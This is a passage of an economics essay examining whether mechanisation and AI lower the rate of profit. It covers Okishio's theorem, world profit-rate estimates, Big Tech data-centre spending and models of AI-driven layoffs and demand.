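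| Net worth | Depreciation per unit of labour | −1.92 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Fixed assets | Fixed assets per unit of labour | −1.31 | 1 | 1.39 |

To check that the long-run effects were not due to chance, they re-estimated each version on 1,000 random resamplings of the data. At least 99 per cent of the estimates were positive.

Li and colleagues attribute the initial fall to the cost of installing machines, laying off workers and reorganising production. Recessions could also explain part of it. When sales drop, companies shed workers faster than equipment, so equipment per worker rises as profits fall, and both reverse in the recovery. Controlling for investment removes some of this effect, but probably not all.

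A bigger difficulty is separating the effect of technique from the effect of wages, since the theorem holds the real wage constant. The estimated effect of wages on profitability is negative, as expected, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Wages and equipment per worker both rose steadily throughout the period, so 70 yearly observations provide little information about the separate effect of each.

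The main version's estimates imply that the rise in equipment per worker would have multiplied the rate of profit by more than six if wages had stayed at their 1947 level. Real wages rose to 2.6 times that level, which by itself would have divided the rate by almost six. Each effect looks too large to believe, but together they nearly cancel out, which fits the actual record, in which the rate of profit fell slightly until the 1990s and rose slightly afterwards.

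Equipment per worker is also a crude measure of technique, because it can rise across the economy when capital-heavy industries grow, even if no firm changes its methods. Li and colleagues did not test Okishio's rule for adopting techniques against Shaikh's, under which firms choose the technique with the higher profit margin, because they thought the available data too poor. They argue instead that if mechanisation raises the rate of profit at a constant wage, most of the techniques firms adopted must have been profitable at the old prices. Some firms may still have followed Shaikh's rule.

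Chinese data suggest that productivity growth raises profitability less in industries that use more fixed capital (Lyu, 2025, *The Falling Rate of Profit under Fixed Capital and Stable Labor Shares*). The effect is still positive in those industries, so this result alone does not contradict Okishio.

### The falling world rate of profit

Marx's supporters usually point to the trend in the rate of profit. *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (Basu, Huato and colleagues, 2021) calculates a world rate by dividing total profits across countries by total capital. Anyone can download the results from the online World Profitability Dashboard.

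The rate of profit is the profit share multiplied by output per unit of capital, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. The table gives average yearly trends for the 25 countries with complete data.

| Period | Rate of profit | Profit share | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1980 | −1.24% | +0.06% | −1.30% |
| 1981–2019 | −0.32% | +0.25% | −0.57% |
| 1960–2019 | −0.52% | +0.27% | −0.79% |

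These trends follow the pattern of Marx-biased technical change. Over the whole period, output per unit of capital fell by 37 per cent and the profit share rose by 17 per cent, which together lowered the rate of profit by about 26 per cent of its initial level.

The 25 countries are mostly rich and include neither China nor India. When Basu and colleagues use every country with data in a given year, the decline after 1981 shrinks to a negligible 0.09 per cent a year, but the set of countries then changes over time. In the published version, Basu, Huato and colleagues (2025) deduct depreciation from profits in the country data and still find a steep fall before 1980 and a weaker one afterwards.

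*Analysing the world rate of profit* (Karambakhsh, 2024) covers 32 countries from 1952 to 2019 and finds a downward trend under four definitions of the rate. A journal article with these results, *Measuring the World Rate of Profit*, came out in March 2026. Roberts, a Marxist economist who produces his own estimates, reports in *Measuring a world rate of profit again* that Karambakhsh's rate for the whole economy fell from 11 per cent in 1966 to 7 per cent in 2019, with a partial recovery between 1982 and 1997. He extended the series to 2023 and found only a slight recovery since the pandemic.

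The evidence for earlier centuries is mostly about interest rates. Michl charts real interest rates on safe government debt since 1700 and finds a decline of about 0.8 percentage points a century. Smith and Ricardo would have taken this as a sign of falling profits, but Michl treats it as only suggestive, because interest rates can fall while profits do not.

### American figures that show no fall since 1970

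The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026) puts the before-tax return of nonfinancial corporations at 10.7 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. The return peaked at 13.6 per cent in 1965 and 1966. Since 1970 it has ranged from a low of 6.9 per cent in 1982 and 2001 to a high of 11.4 per cent in 2021. Whether the series shows a fall or a rise therefore depends on the starting year, since the latest return is lower than in 1965 but higher than in 1982.

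The Bureau's figures also show what produced the recent rise. Between 2004 and 2024, output per dollar of capital fell by about 6 per cent, as Marx would have expected. But the share of output that went to profit and interest rose from 18.7 to 23.5 per cent, an increase of 26 per cent, so the return rose from 9.1 to 10.7 per cent. In the world data, the two parts moved in the same directions, but the rise in the profit share did not outweigh the fall in output per dollar of capital.

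These returns use the replacement cost of assets, so they are closer to the material rate of profit than to the temporal rate. They also include interest and leave out banks.

Total profits have grown quickly too. Roberts (2026), in *Global profits*, calculates that corporate profits in five major economies grew by an average of 7.7 per cent a year in the first half of the 2020s, about twice as fast as in the 2010s. The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Global gains surge* that the 4,000 largest nonfinancial companies made 50 per cent more economic profit (profit above a normal return on capital) in 2020–24 than in 2005–09, after inflation. But total profit can rise while the rate of profit falls, as Marx pointed out.

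### Why a falling rate does not refute the theorem

A one-quarter fall in the world rate of profit, if it happened, would contradict Okishio's theorem only if real wages had not risen. In most of these countries, they rose a great deal.

Karambakhsh argues that wages did not squeeze profits, because labour's share of income has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century. The profit share still rose little, because depreciation absorbed a growing share of output. But real wages can rise even as labour's share falls. In the one-good example, where the new technique raises output per worker by 2 per cent, a wage rise of 1.5 per cent lifts the profit share from 40 to 40.3 per cent but lowers the rate of profit from 10 to 9.98 per cent.

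A better comparison is with what firms would have earned at today's wages if they had kept their old techniques. Suppose wages took 60 per cent of American output in 1947. Paying the real wage of 2018, which was 2.6 times higher, would then have cost 157 per cent of what workers could produce with 1947 methods, leaving no profit. Newer techniques made those wages affordable, even if the rate of profit fell.

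The trend therefore fits the view that profit rates fall because wages rise with productivity. It gives less support to Marx's stronger claim that mechanisation lowers the rate by itself, because nobody can observe what the rate would have been if techniques had changed while wages stayed the same.

### Whether firms adopted only profitable techniques

Researchers can also test the theory by looking at the techniques firms chose. In Michl's model, firms that want a higher rate of profit adopt a Marx-biased technique only if the profit share is below a threshold. Researchers calculate this threshold from a country's actual growth in output per worker and fall in output per unit of capital, then compare it with the country's profit share.

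In the rich countries that Michl and Foley first examined, almost every observation passed this test comfortably. Michl later refined the test by estimating the profit share on newly installed machines, and 13 of 14 countries passed. Greece failed, but a technique can fail this version of the test and still raise the rate of profit.

The results became less clear when researchers added developing countries. Basu in 2010, and Travis Campbell and Daniele Tavani in 2019, found a number of cases in which firms had apparently adopted techniques that lowered their rate of profit. Two other studies found few such cases. Michl suspects that the difference comes from how national accounts treat the self-employed. If employees earn 40 per cent of national income and self-employed farmers and shopkeepers earn 30 per cent, counting everything except employees' pay as profit gives a profit share of 60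 per cent. But if two-thirds of the self-employed income is really pay for their work, the profit share is only 40 per cent. With this correction, a country whose firms seemed to have adopted techniques that lowered their profit rate may no longer appear to have done so.

Expected wage increases could explain other failures, because they raise the threshold and most studies leave them out. Any failures that remain after both corrections would be evidence for Shaikh's view that competition forces firms to accept lower returns. But the cases that pass are not evidence against his view, because a technique that raises the rate of profit usually raises the profit margin too. Michl concludes that the data are not yet enough to decide between the two rules.

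### Spending on AI infrastructure

Data centres are a current example of companies investing heavily in equipment that may replace labour. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five technology companies will spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *3万亿美元AI豪赌*, cites Bloomberg's count that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, about $1.3 trillion on leases and $1.9 trillion on other purchases.

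Alphabet alone has committed over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, slightly less than half of it for data-centre leases of up to 30 years that have not yet started. Not all of this money is for AI. For example, Meta's total includes consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's totals include content licences.

This spending has pushed free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) below zero at Alphabet and Meta. Oracle's is also negative, and the company doesn't expect it to recover until 2028. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that cash from operations no longer covers spending at the five biggest technology companies.

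A company can have negative free cash flow and still report a profit. Suppose its operations bring in $100 billion a year and it spends $120 billion on data centres that last six years. Its free cash flow is minus $20 billion. But it spreads the cost over six years in its accounts, so it deducts only $20 billion in the first year and reports a profit of $80 billion. If it spends the same amount every year, the deduction grows to $120 billion by the sixth year, and the company makes a loss unless its revenue has grown. Lair (2026) warns in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that most of the cost has yet to reach companies' income statements.

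AI developers are already making losses. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (Timcke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had annual recurring revenue of $47 billion by mid-2026.

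### How long the equipment lasts and how fast prices fall

The return on this investment depends heavily on how soon companies have to replace their equipment. A chip can become uneconomic long before it breaks if newer chips do the same work with much less electricity. The table shows how much the $828 billion would have to bring in each year, after running costs, to earn the average American return of 10.7 per cent. The calculation spreads the cost evenly over the equipment's life and measures the return on the original outlay.

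| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly return at 10.7% | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $276bn | $89bn | $365bn |
| 5 years | $166bn | $89bn | $254bn |
| 10 years | $83bn | $89bn | $171bn |

Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, so no single row describes the whole investment. But even the last total, which covers only one year's spending, is almost twice the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic before subtracting their running costs.

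The technology companies also earn income by using AI in their own products and renting computing power to many customers besides the two developers. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) reported in July that Alphabet's cloud revenue had risen by 82 per cent, though investors paid more attention to its spending.

Falling prices can reduce the return on equipment as much as a short working life can. Suppose a server costs $100,000, lasts five years and earns $50,000 in its first year after running costs. If its earnings stay the same, the investment returns 41 per cent a year. If cheaper competing services reduce its earnings by 30 per cent a year, the return is 16 per cent. If its earnings halve every year, the server earns slightly less than $97,000 over its life and never pays for itself.

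The server does the same amount of work in all three cases, and customers save the income the owner loses. A rapid fall in the price of AI services can therefore ruin the companies that supply them while raising profits in every industry that uses them. The owner can avoid the loss only by foreseeing the price fall and not buying the server, or by finding enough extra work for it.

### How each side would interpret the spending

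Okishio's supporters would look at how AI affects the firms that use it. If AI cuts the cost of goods used to produce everything else, and real wages stay the same, the general rate of profit rises once prices have settled. This holds even if the original owners of the data centres never recover what they paid, because that loss occurs during the transition between equilibria, which the theorem does not describe.

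Roberts reports that labour's share of US national income has dropped to a historic low, and that the rate of profit in productive industries, which exclude finance, property and government, has risen since 2020. Economists who think that profit rates fall because wages rise would expect this when pay lags far enough behind productivity. The investor Ruchir Sharma instead attributes more than half of corporate profits to government deficits. Roberts rejects this explanation but agrees that much depends on AI, and expects the US rate of profit to rise further if AI lets companies shed enough labour.

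Supporters of temporal valuation would count the data centres at the price companies paid and look closely at debts and leases. A company that builds with its own cash can survive a fall in the price of computing, although its owners become poorer. A company that has signed a 30-year lease still owes the same rent, however far that price falls.

If Shaikh is right, companies invest in AI because they fear losing customers to a rival that invests first. The AI market is more like the example of two rival firms buying a machine than Okishio's economy of many small firms. McKinsey's *Global economic profit bounces back to an all-time high* puts the return on invested capital between 2020 and 2024 at 41 per cent for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of American technology companies, and 10 per cent for other companies. Competition has not equalised returns between the two groups. If more spending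 lowered returns for all seven, they could still earn higher returns than other companies. But they would also spend heavily if they expected AI to be profitable, so the size of their investment can't show whether they are motivated by expected profit or fear of rivals.

Timcke gives a more traditional Marxist interpretation, in which AI companies have a rapidly rising organic composition of capital. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost several million dollars in computing, GPT-4 probably cost $50 million to $100 million, and later models may cost up to $1 billion. Timcke regards a trained model as fixed capital because its owner can use it repeatedly, and expects it to lose value if it doesn't earn enough. He admits that without audited accounts from the leading developers, he can only infer that the organic composition is rising.

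The inference is plausible, but it does not imply that the general rate of profit will fall. In the two-industry example, both the machine makers' organic composition and the general rate of profit rose. Timcke also writes that serving more users costs almost nothing. That claim is hard to reconcile with how much companies are spending on computing.

### AI losses and the general rate of profit

OpenAI's loss is small compared with total profits. American nonfinancial companies earned $2,771 billion before tax in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). At the third-quarter pace, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion a year, or 1.6 per cent of that amount. Part of the loss is also profit for other companies, since developers spend much of their money on chips and computing power from suppliers that charge more than their costs.

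Returns in one industry can also fall for years while the average rises. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates a separate return for the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data processing. Between 2016 and 2024, the sector's profits grew by 25 per cent but the value of its assets grew by 74 per cent, so its return dropped from 15.1 to 10.9 per cent. Over the same years, the return for all nonfinancial corporations rose from 9.2 to 10.7 per cent.

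The data centres, by contrast, are large enough to lower the average return if they fail. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported in July that total spending had already passed $1 trillion. American nonfinancial corporations had $27.7 trillion of produced assets in 2024. If companies added $828 billion of equipment that earned nothing beyond its running costs, the average return would fall from 10.7 to 10.4 per cent. If the equipment also wore out in five years, depreciation would lower it to 9.8 per cent.

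This calculation treats all the spending as American and assumes that customers gain nothing from the extra computing power, so it overstates the likely damage from one bad year. Several such years in a row could lower the average by much more, until companies wrote off the equipment and stopped replacing it.

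## Whether firms have a reason to stop replacing workers with AI

Whatever the owners of data centres earn, their customers have to choose between paying people and paying for autonomous AI, which completes work without a person carrying out or directing each step. The main theories largely agree on what one firm gains by switching, but they disagree on what happens to the general rate of profit once every firm has switched.

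| Theory | What one firm gains from AI | When it stops replacing workers | General rate of profit once all firms have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okishio's theorem, with constant real wages | Lower unit costs, and so a higher rate of profit until rivals copy it | When AI no longer lowers its unit cost | Rises if the industry is basic, otherwise stays the same |
| Wages rise with productivity | The same, at the wage it expects to pay | When AI no longer lowers its unit cost at that wage | Falls if wages rise by more than enough to absorb the gain |
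| Temporal valuation (TSSI) | The same, but it must recover what it paid for equipment while prices fall | When it expects too little revenue to justify the outlay | Can fall while prices are dropping, even if real wages don't rise |
| Shaikh's criterion | Lower operating costs, so it can undersell rivals even if it earns less on its capital | When AI no longer lowers its operating cost | Can fall even if real wages don't rise |

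A fall in the general rate of profit doesn't give a single firm a reason to keep its workers in any of these theories. As with earlier machines, a firm that kept its workers couldn't change the general rate and would only have higher costs than its competitors.

A lower general rate of profit can make AI more attractive. Suppose a firm could buy AI equipment for £1,000 and save £95 a year after allowing for wear, a return of 9.5 per cent. It will buy the equipment if it can earn only 9 per cent elsewhere, but not if it can earn 10. A falling rate may discourage investment in general, because owners have less profit to reinvest and less to gain by reinvesting it. That would slow the spread of AI without making workers the better choice.

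Firms may stop before replacing all their workers. In every row of the table, a firm keeps its workers wherever AI would not improve the firm's own costs or returns. It would replace all of them only if AI were the better choice for every task, including the hardest to automate.

### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

None of the four theories counts the sales that firms lose when the workers they replace have less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model around this loss. Several identical firms sell the same product at the same price, and each decides how many of its tasks to give to AI. Let w be the wage for a task and z the cost of having AI do it. Workers spend a share m of their income on the industry's product, and new jobs or benefits replace a share q of the pay they lose. Replacing one worker then has three effects:

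- The firm saves w − z.
- The industry loses m(1 − q)w in sales.
- The firm itself loses only m(1 − q)w/N of those sales, where N is the number of firms.

A firm therefore starts to automate if

w − z > m(1 − q)w/N

but the firms gain jointly only if the saving exceeds the whole loss, m(1 − q)w.

Suppose seven firms each have 200 tasks. A person costs £100 a task and AI costs £30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of lost pay. Fitting AI into the business costs extra, from almost nothing for the easiest task to £100 for the hardest. These values, except the number of tasks and the £100 wage, come from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' illustrations.

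Replacing a worker saves a firm £70. The worker's income falls by £70, and the worker spends £35 less on the product. The seven firms share that lost revenue equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses £5. It gains as long as fitting AI to the next task costs less than £65, so it automates 130 of its 200 tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the full £35 and each stop at 70 tasks. The table shows how one firm's profit changes compared with no automation at any firm.

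| | The other six automate 70 tasks each | The other six automate 130 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 70 tasks | +£1,225 | −£575 |
| This firm automates 130 tasks | +£2,125 | +£325 |

Each firm does better with 130 tasks whatever the others do, so all seven choose 130, even if they foresee the result. Each gains £325 instead of £1,225, and workers lose 45.5 per cent of their income instead of 24.5 per cent. The firms' incentives are the same as when two rivals each buy a machine, but in that case the price fell because the firms produced more, while here it falls because customers have less to spend.

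The seven firms still earn more than they would have without AI, so "trap" is a strong word for this case. It fits better when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs £80 a task, automating a task saves the firm £20 but costs the industry £35. Each firm still automates 30 tasks because it bears only £5 of that loss, and each ends up £675 worse off than if none had automated.

Competition makes the problem worse, as the original example shows when the number of firms changes.

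| Number of firms | Lost sales each firm bears per automated task | Tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £35 | 35% | +£1,225 |
| 2 | £17.50 | 52.5% | +£919 |
| 7 | £5 | 65% | +£325 |
| Very many | Almost nothing | 70% | About zero |

A monopolist stops replacing workers at the best level for the industry because it bears the whole loss of customers. With very many firms, that loss cancels everything they save. Letting new firms enter doesn't solve this, since it usually adds competitors.

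Better AI can also widen the gap. If AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm expects to win sales from its rivals by automating, but these gains cancel out when all firms automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that customers then get more goods for their money, a benefit that their measure of welfare leaves out.

### Policies, wages and owners' spending

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies and ask what happens if wages fall or owners spend more of their profits on the industry's product. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

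| Change | Tasks each firm automates | Best level for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income from general revenue | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises replaced pay from 30 to 65 per cent | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
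| Tax of £30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |
| Wage falls to £80 | 46% | 22% |
| Owners spend half their profits on the product | 61% | 35% |

A basic income raises sales by the same amount whatever any one firm does, so it doesn't change the firm's choice. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because the choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest after tax. Retraining narrows the gap by making automation less harmful rather than by reducing automation. An agreement among firms is fragile because each member would gain by breaking it.

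The £30 tax on automated tasks works because it equals the part of the £35 loss that falls on the other six firms. To collect it, the government would have to measure how many tasks each firm has automated. If only one country imposed the tax, automation might move abroad.

Falling wages slow automation because replacing cheaper workers saves less. But the seven firms would stop automating only if the wage dropped to about £31.60, barely above the cost of AI. At that wage, workers would keep their jobs but earn less than a third of their old pay.

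If AI became cheap and easy enough to use, even firms that cooperated would make the most profit by automating every task. There would then be no excess automation for a tax on automation to correct, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing profits to fund a basic income instead.

This model explains why firms may keep automating after automation has begun to hurt them as a group. It doesn't show that the general rate of profit falls, because it covers only one industry and doesn't include the capital stock needed to calculate a rate. It also doesn't count the £30 that a firm pays for AI as anyone's revenue, although in a real economy the AI supplier would receive it.

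### Kalecki's profit equation

For a whole economy, the connection between wages and profits looks different. Ignore government and foreign trade for a moment, and suppose that workers spend everything they earn. Firms sell their output to workers, to owners and to other firms that are investing. The income from these sales goes to wages and profits, and wages equal what workers spend, so

profits = investment + capitalists' consumption

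Causation in an equation like this could run in either direction. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* (1968) that spending determines profits. Capitalists can decide how much to invest and consume next year, but they can't decide how much they will sell or earn. This year's investment also results from earlier decisions, because construction takes time.

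Suppose firms pay £600bn in wages and invest £250bn, while owners consume £150bn. Gross profit, before depreciation, is £400bn. If AI halves the wage bill and nothing else changes, firms save £300bn in wages but lose £300bn in sales to workers, so profit is still £400bn. If weak sales then lead firms to invest £100bn less, profit falls to £300bn. If they invest £100bn more, in data centres for example, it rises to £500bn.

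When the theory includes government and foreign trade, a budget deficit and an export surplus add to profits, while workers' saving reduces them. Government borrowing to support people who have lost their jobs therefore also supports profits. *Kalecki's determination of profit* applied the theory to American data for 1947–1985 and found that the theory explained 96 per cent of the variation in real gross profits. This close fit is weak evidence about causes, because national accounts link profits to these kinds of spending by definition.

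Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see early signs of strain in two American figures from 2026. In the first quarter, business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to economic growth, and in March the personal saving rate dropped to 3.6 per cent. Kalecki's equation implies, however, that higher investment and lower saving by workers both raise profits, at least while they last.

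Investment also adds to the capital on which firms must earn a return. Suppose capital in the example is £4,000bn, so the gross rate of profit is 10 per cent, and £250bn of investment is just enough to replace worn-out equipment. Firms then invest an extra £100bn a year for five years, and none of the new equipment wears out in that time. The rate rises to 12.5 per cent in the first year. When investment falls back to £250bn, profit falls back to £400bn, but capital is now £4,500bn, so the rate is 8.9 per cent, below the original 10 per cent.

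Economists also disagree about whether layoffs would make it harder to finance more AI. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when income from capital and artificial labour yields enough saving to pay for further automation. It notes that workers' saving is one source of this funding. In Kalecki's account, investment generates the profits that pay for it, so losing workers' saving should not hold investment back.

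### The same problem in a whole economy

The model in Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) includes saving, investment and interest rates. Workers spend all their income, and owners save a larger share as they get richer. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do, which raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent. The table gives the long-run results for two central-bank policies, calculated from the paper's equations and parameter values.

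| | Before AI | Central bank keeps the real interest rate constant | Central bank maintains full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' total income, before wear | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Hourly real wage | 100 | 101.4 | 104.5 |
| Rate of return on capital, after wear | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

If the interest rate is constant, each firm automates to cut its costs, but owners as a group gain nothing. They receive a larger share of a smaller output, and the rate of return doesn't change. If there is full employment, owners' total income rises, but they save so much that capital grows faster than their income, and the rate of return falls.

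Fornaro and Wolf argue that policy may decide whether AI causes a slump. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly accept that if owners save more, interest rates can fall until other people borrow and spend the money. That spending replaces the lost demand, so in an economy without frictions there is no case for their tax. But they think demand stays low if interest rates are already near zero, or if people who have lost their jobs can't borrow against future earnings.

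### Two models of automation and profitability

Profit can also rise while output falls. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy with one firm that faces no competition for customers or workers. The firm has 50 units of capital, which it can use with workers or in an automated process that needs none.

At first the firm employs about 20 people and ignores the automated process. When a unit of capital in that process yields 1.2 units of output, a worker would add about 1.9 units, but nobody will work for less than 2, so the firm employs no one. With Barkan's parameter values, output drops from about 96 units to 60, but the firm saves 44 units of wages, so the owners receive 60 units instead of 52. Their return on the same capital is about 16 per cent higher.

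If the automated process keeps improving, output eventually passes its old level. With some other parameter values, output never falls. Barkan doesn't offer the model as a description of a real economy, and a rival firm or an owner who built more capital could change the result. But the model shows that lower output need not discourage automation, because an owner who receives all the profit has no reason to care about total output.

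In contrast, *Back to the Surplus* (Jacobo, 2022) presents a growth model in which automation can lower the rate of profit. Profit in this model is the surplus over wages and wear on equipment. Bargaining between workers and employers determines the ratio of this surplus to those costs.

Suppose annual costs are £100, including £30 for wear on equipment, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. The equipment is then worth £300. If profit is 30 per cent of costs, owners earn £30, a rate of profit of 10 per cent. If automation raises wear to £40 of every £100 of costs, the equipment behind those costs is worth £400. If profit stays at 30 per cent of costs, the rate of profit falls to 7.5 per cent. This is Marx's argument with the ratio of profit to costs in place of the rate of exploitation.

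The example has the same weakness, because it keeps constant a ratio that automation may change. If profit rose to 40 per cent of costs, the rate of profit would stay at 10 per cent. Jacobo proves that automation can raise or lower this ratio, depending on the model's parameters, so a falling rate of profit is not a general result.

Firms in the model also choose machines by Lyu's rule, which doesn't account for what the extra capital could earn elsewhere. In the American data, Jacobo finds that automation can explain much of the fall in labour's share of income after 2000, but not the surge in profitability that began in the early 1980s. Weaker unions and lower benefits explain the surge better.

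### Whether AI raises or lowers wages

The argument that profit rates fall because wages rise with productivity holds only if AI raises real wages, or at least does not stop them from rising. Whether it does depends partly on how closely AI can substitute for people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) implies that, if a third of income goes to physical capital, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour must be below 3 for more AI to increase the demand for labour at a given wage. An elasticity below 3 means that when AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms increase their use of AI relative to labour by less than 3 per cent.

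AI can therefore be a fairly good substitute for people and still make them more valuable to employers. But fully autonomous AI that could do everything a worker does would be a perfect substitute and would reduce the demand for labour in this model.

New kinds of work can also support wages. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks for people keep pace with automation, but at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear. If labour's share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the profit share rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and the rate of profit falls only if output per unit of capital drops by more than a third.

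Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows more about jobs than about pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them, roughly 5 per cent. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary.

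Early research suggests that AI has affected entry-level workers most. But these figures include only the cuts that employers attributed to AI. They leave out people firms never hired and don't show whether the remaining workers earn more or less. In earlier waves of layoffs, many people who lost their jobs earned less for years afterwards. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that job losses are not yet large enough for their model to predict a visible fall in profits.

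Wages may also fall before they rise. In Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment case, real wages drop at first because machines take over tasks before firms have built enough new capital to make the remaining workers much more productive. As capital grows, wages recover and end up 4.5 per cent above their starting level, while the rate of return drops from 5.5 to 4.7 per cent. If the real wage had stayed at its starting level, the same technology would have raised the return to about 5.9 per cent, in line with Okishio's theorem.

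The wage-based case for falling profits is therefore strongest if AI makes people more productive and owners compete to hire them. If AI replaces workers faster than new jobs appear, real wages may stagnate or fall, and the theory predicts a higher rate of profit. If firms make machines without labour, as in the labour-free example, wages will no longer affect the general rate of profit.

### What limits AI besides wages and profit

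All of these models take AI's cost and abilities as given or assume that they improve at a set pace. In practice, both depend on how much computing power is available, how reliable AI is and what the law allows.

If firms want more computing power than suppliers can provide, its price rises. In the example of seven firms, raising the cost of AI from £30 to £60 a task would reduce automation from 65 to 35 per cent. Firms might still want to replace more workers once suppliers had built more data centres and power stations.

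Mistakes also add to the cost, but how much they matter to the firm depends on who pays. Suppose AI makes one more serious mistake in every hundred tasks than a person would, and each costs £2,000. That adds £20 to the average cost of a task. If the firm is liable, it automates 45 per cent of its tasks. If customers bear the loss, it still automates 65 per cent.

Firms can pay people to check AI's work, but this reduces what they save on wages. In a 2025 working paper cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that as AI gets more reliable, motivating people to check it properly becomes prohibitively expensive. A firm may then drop the checks and accept occasional mistakes, or keep people on the tasks where one mistake could ruin the firm.

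Regulation can stop automation even where AI is cheaper. If the law requires a doctor to approve a prescription, a clinic has to pay for the doctor however good its software is. Fornaro and Wolf put a ceiling on the share of tasks that machines can do. They treat it as a limit of technology, but a legal requirement would have the same effect. Firms would automate up to the ceiling and stop, even if they could earn more by going further.
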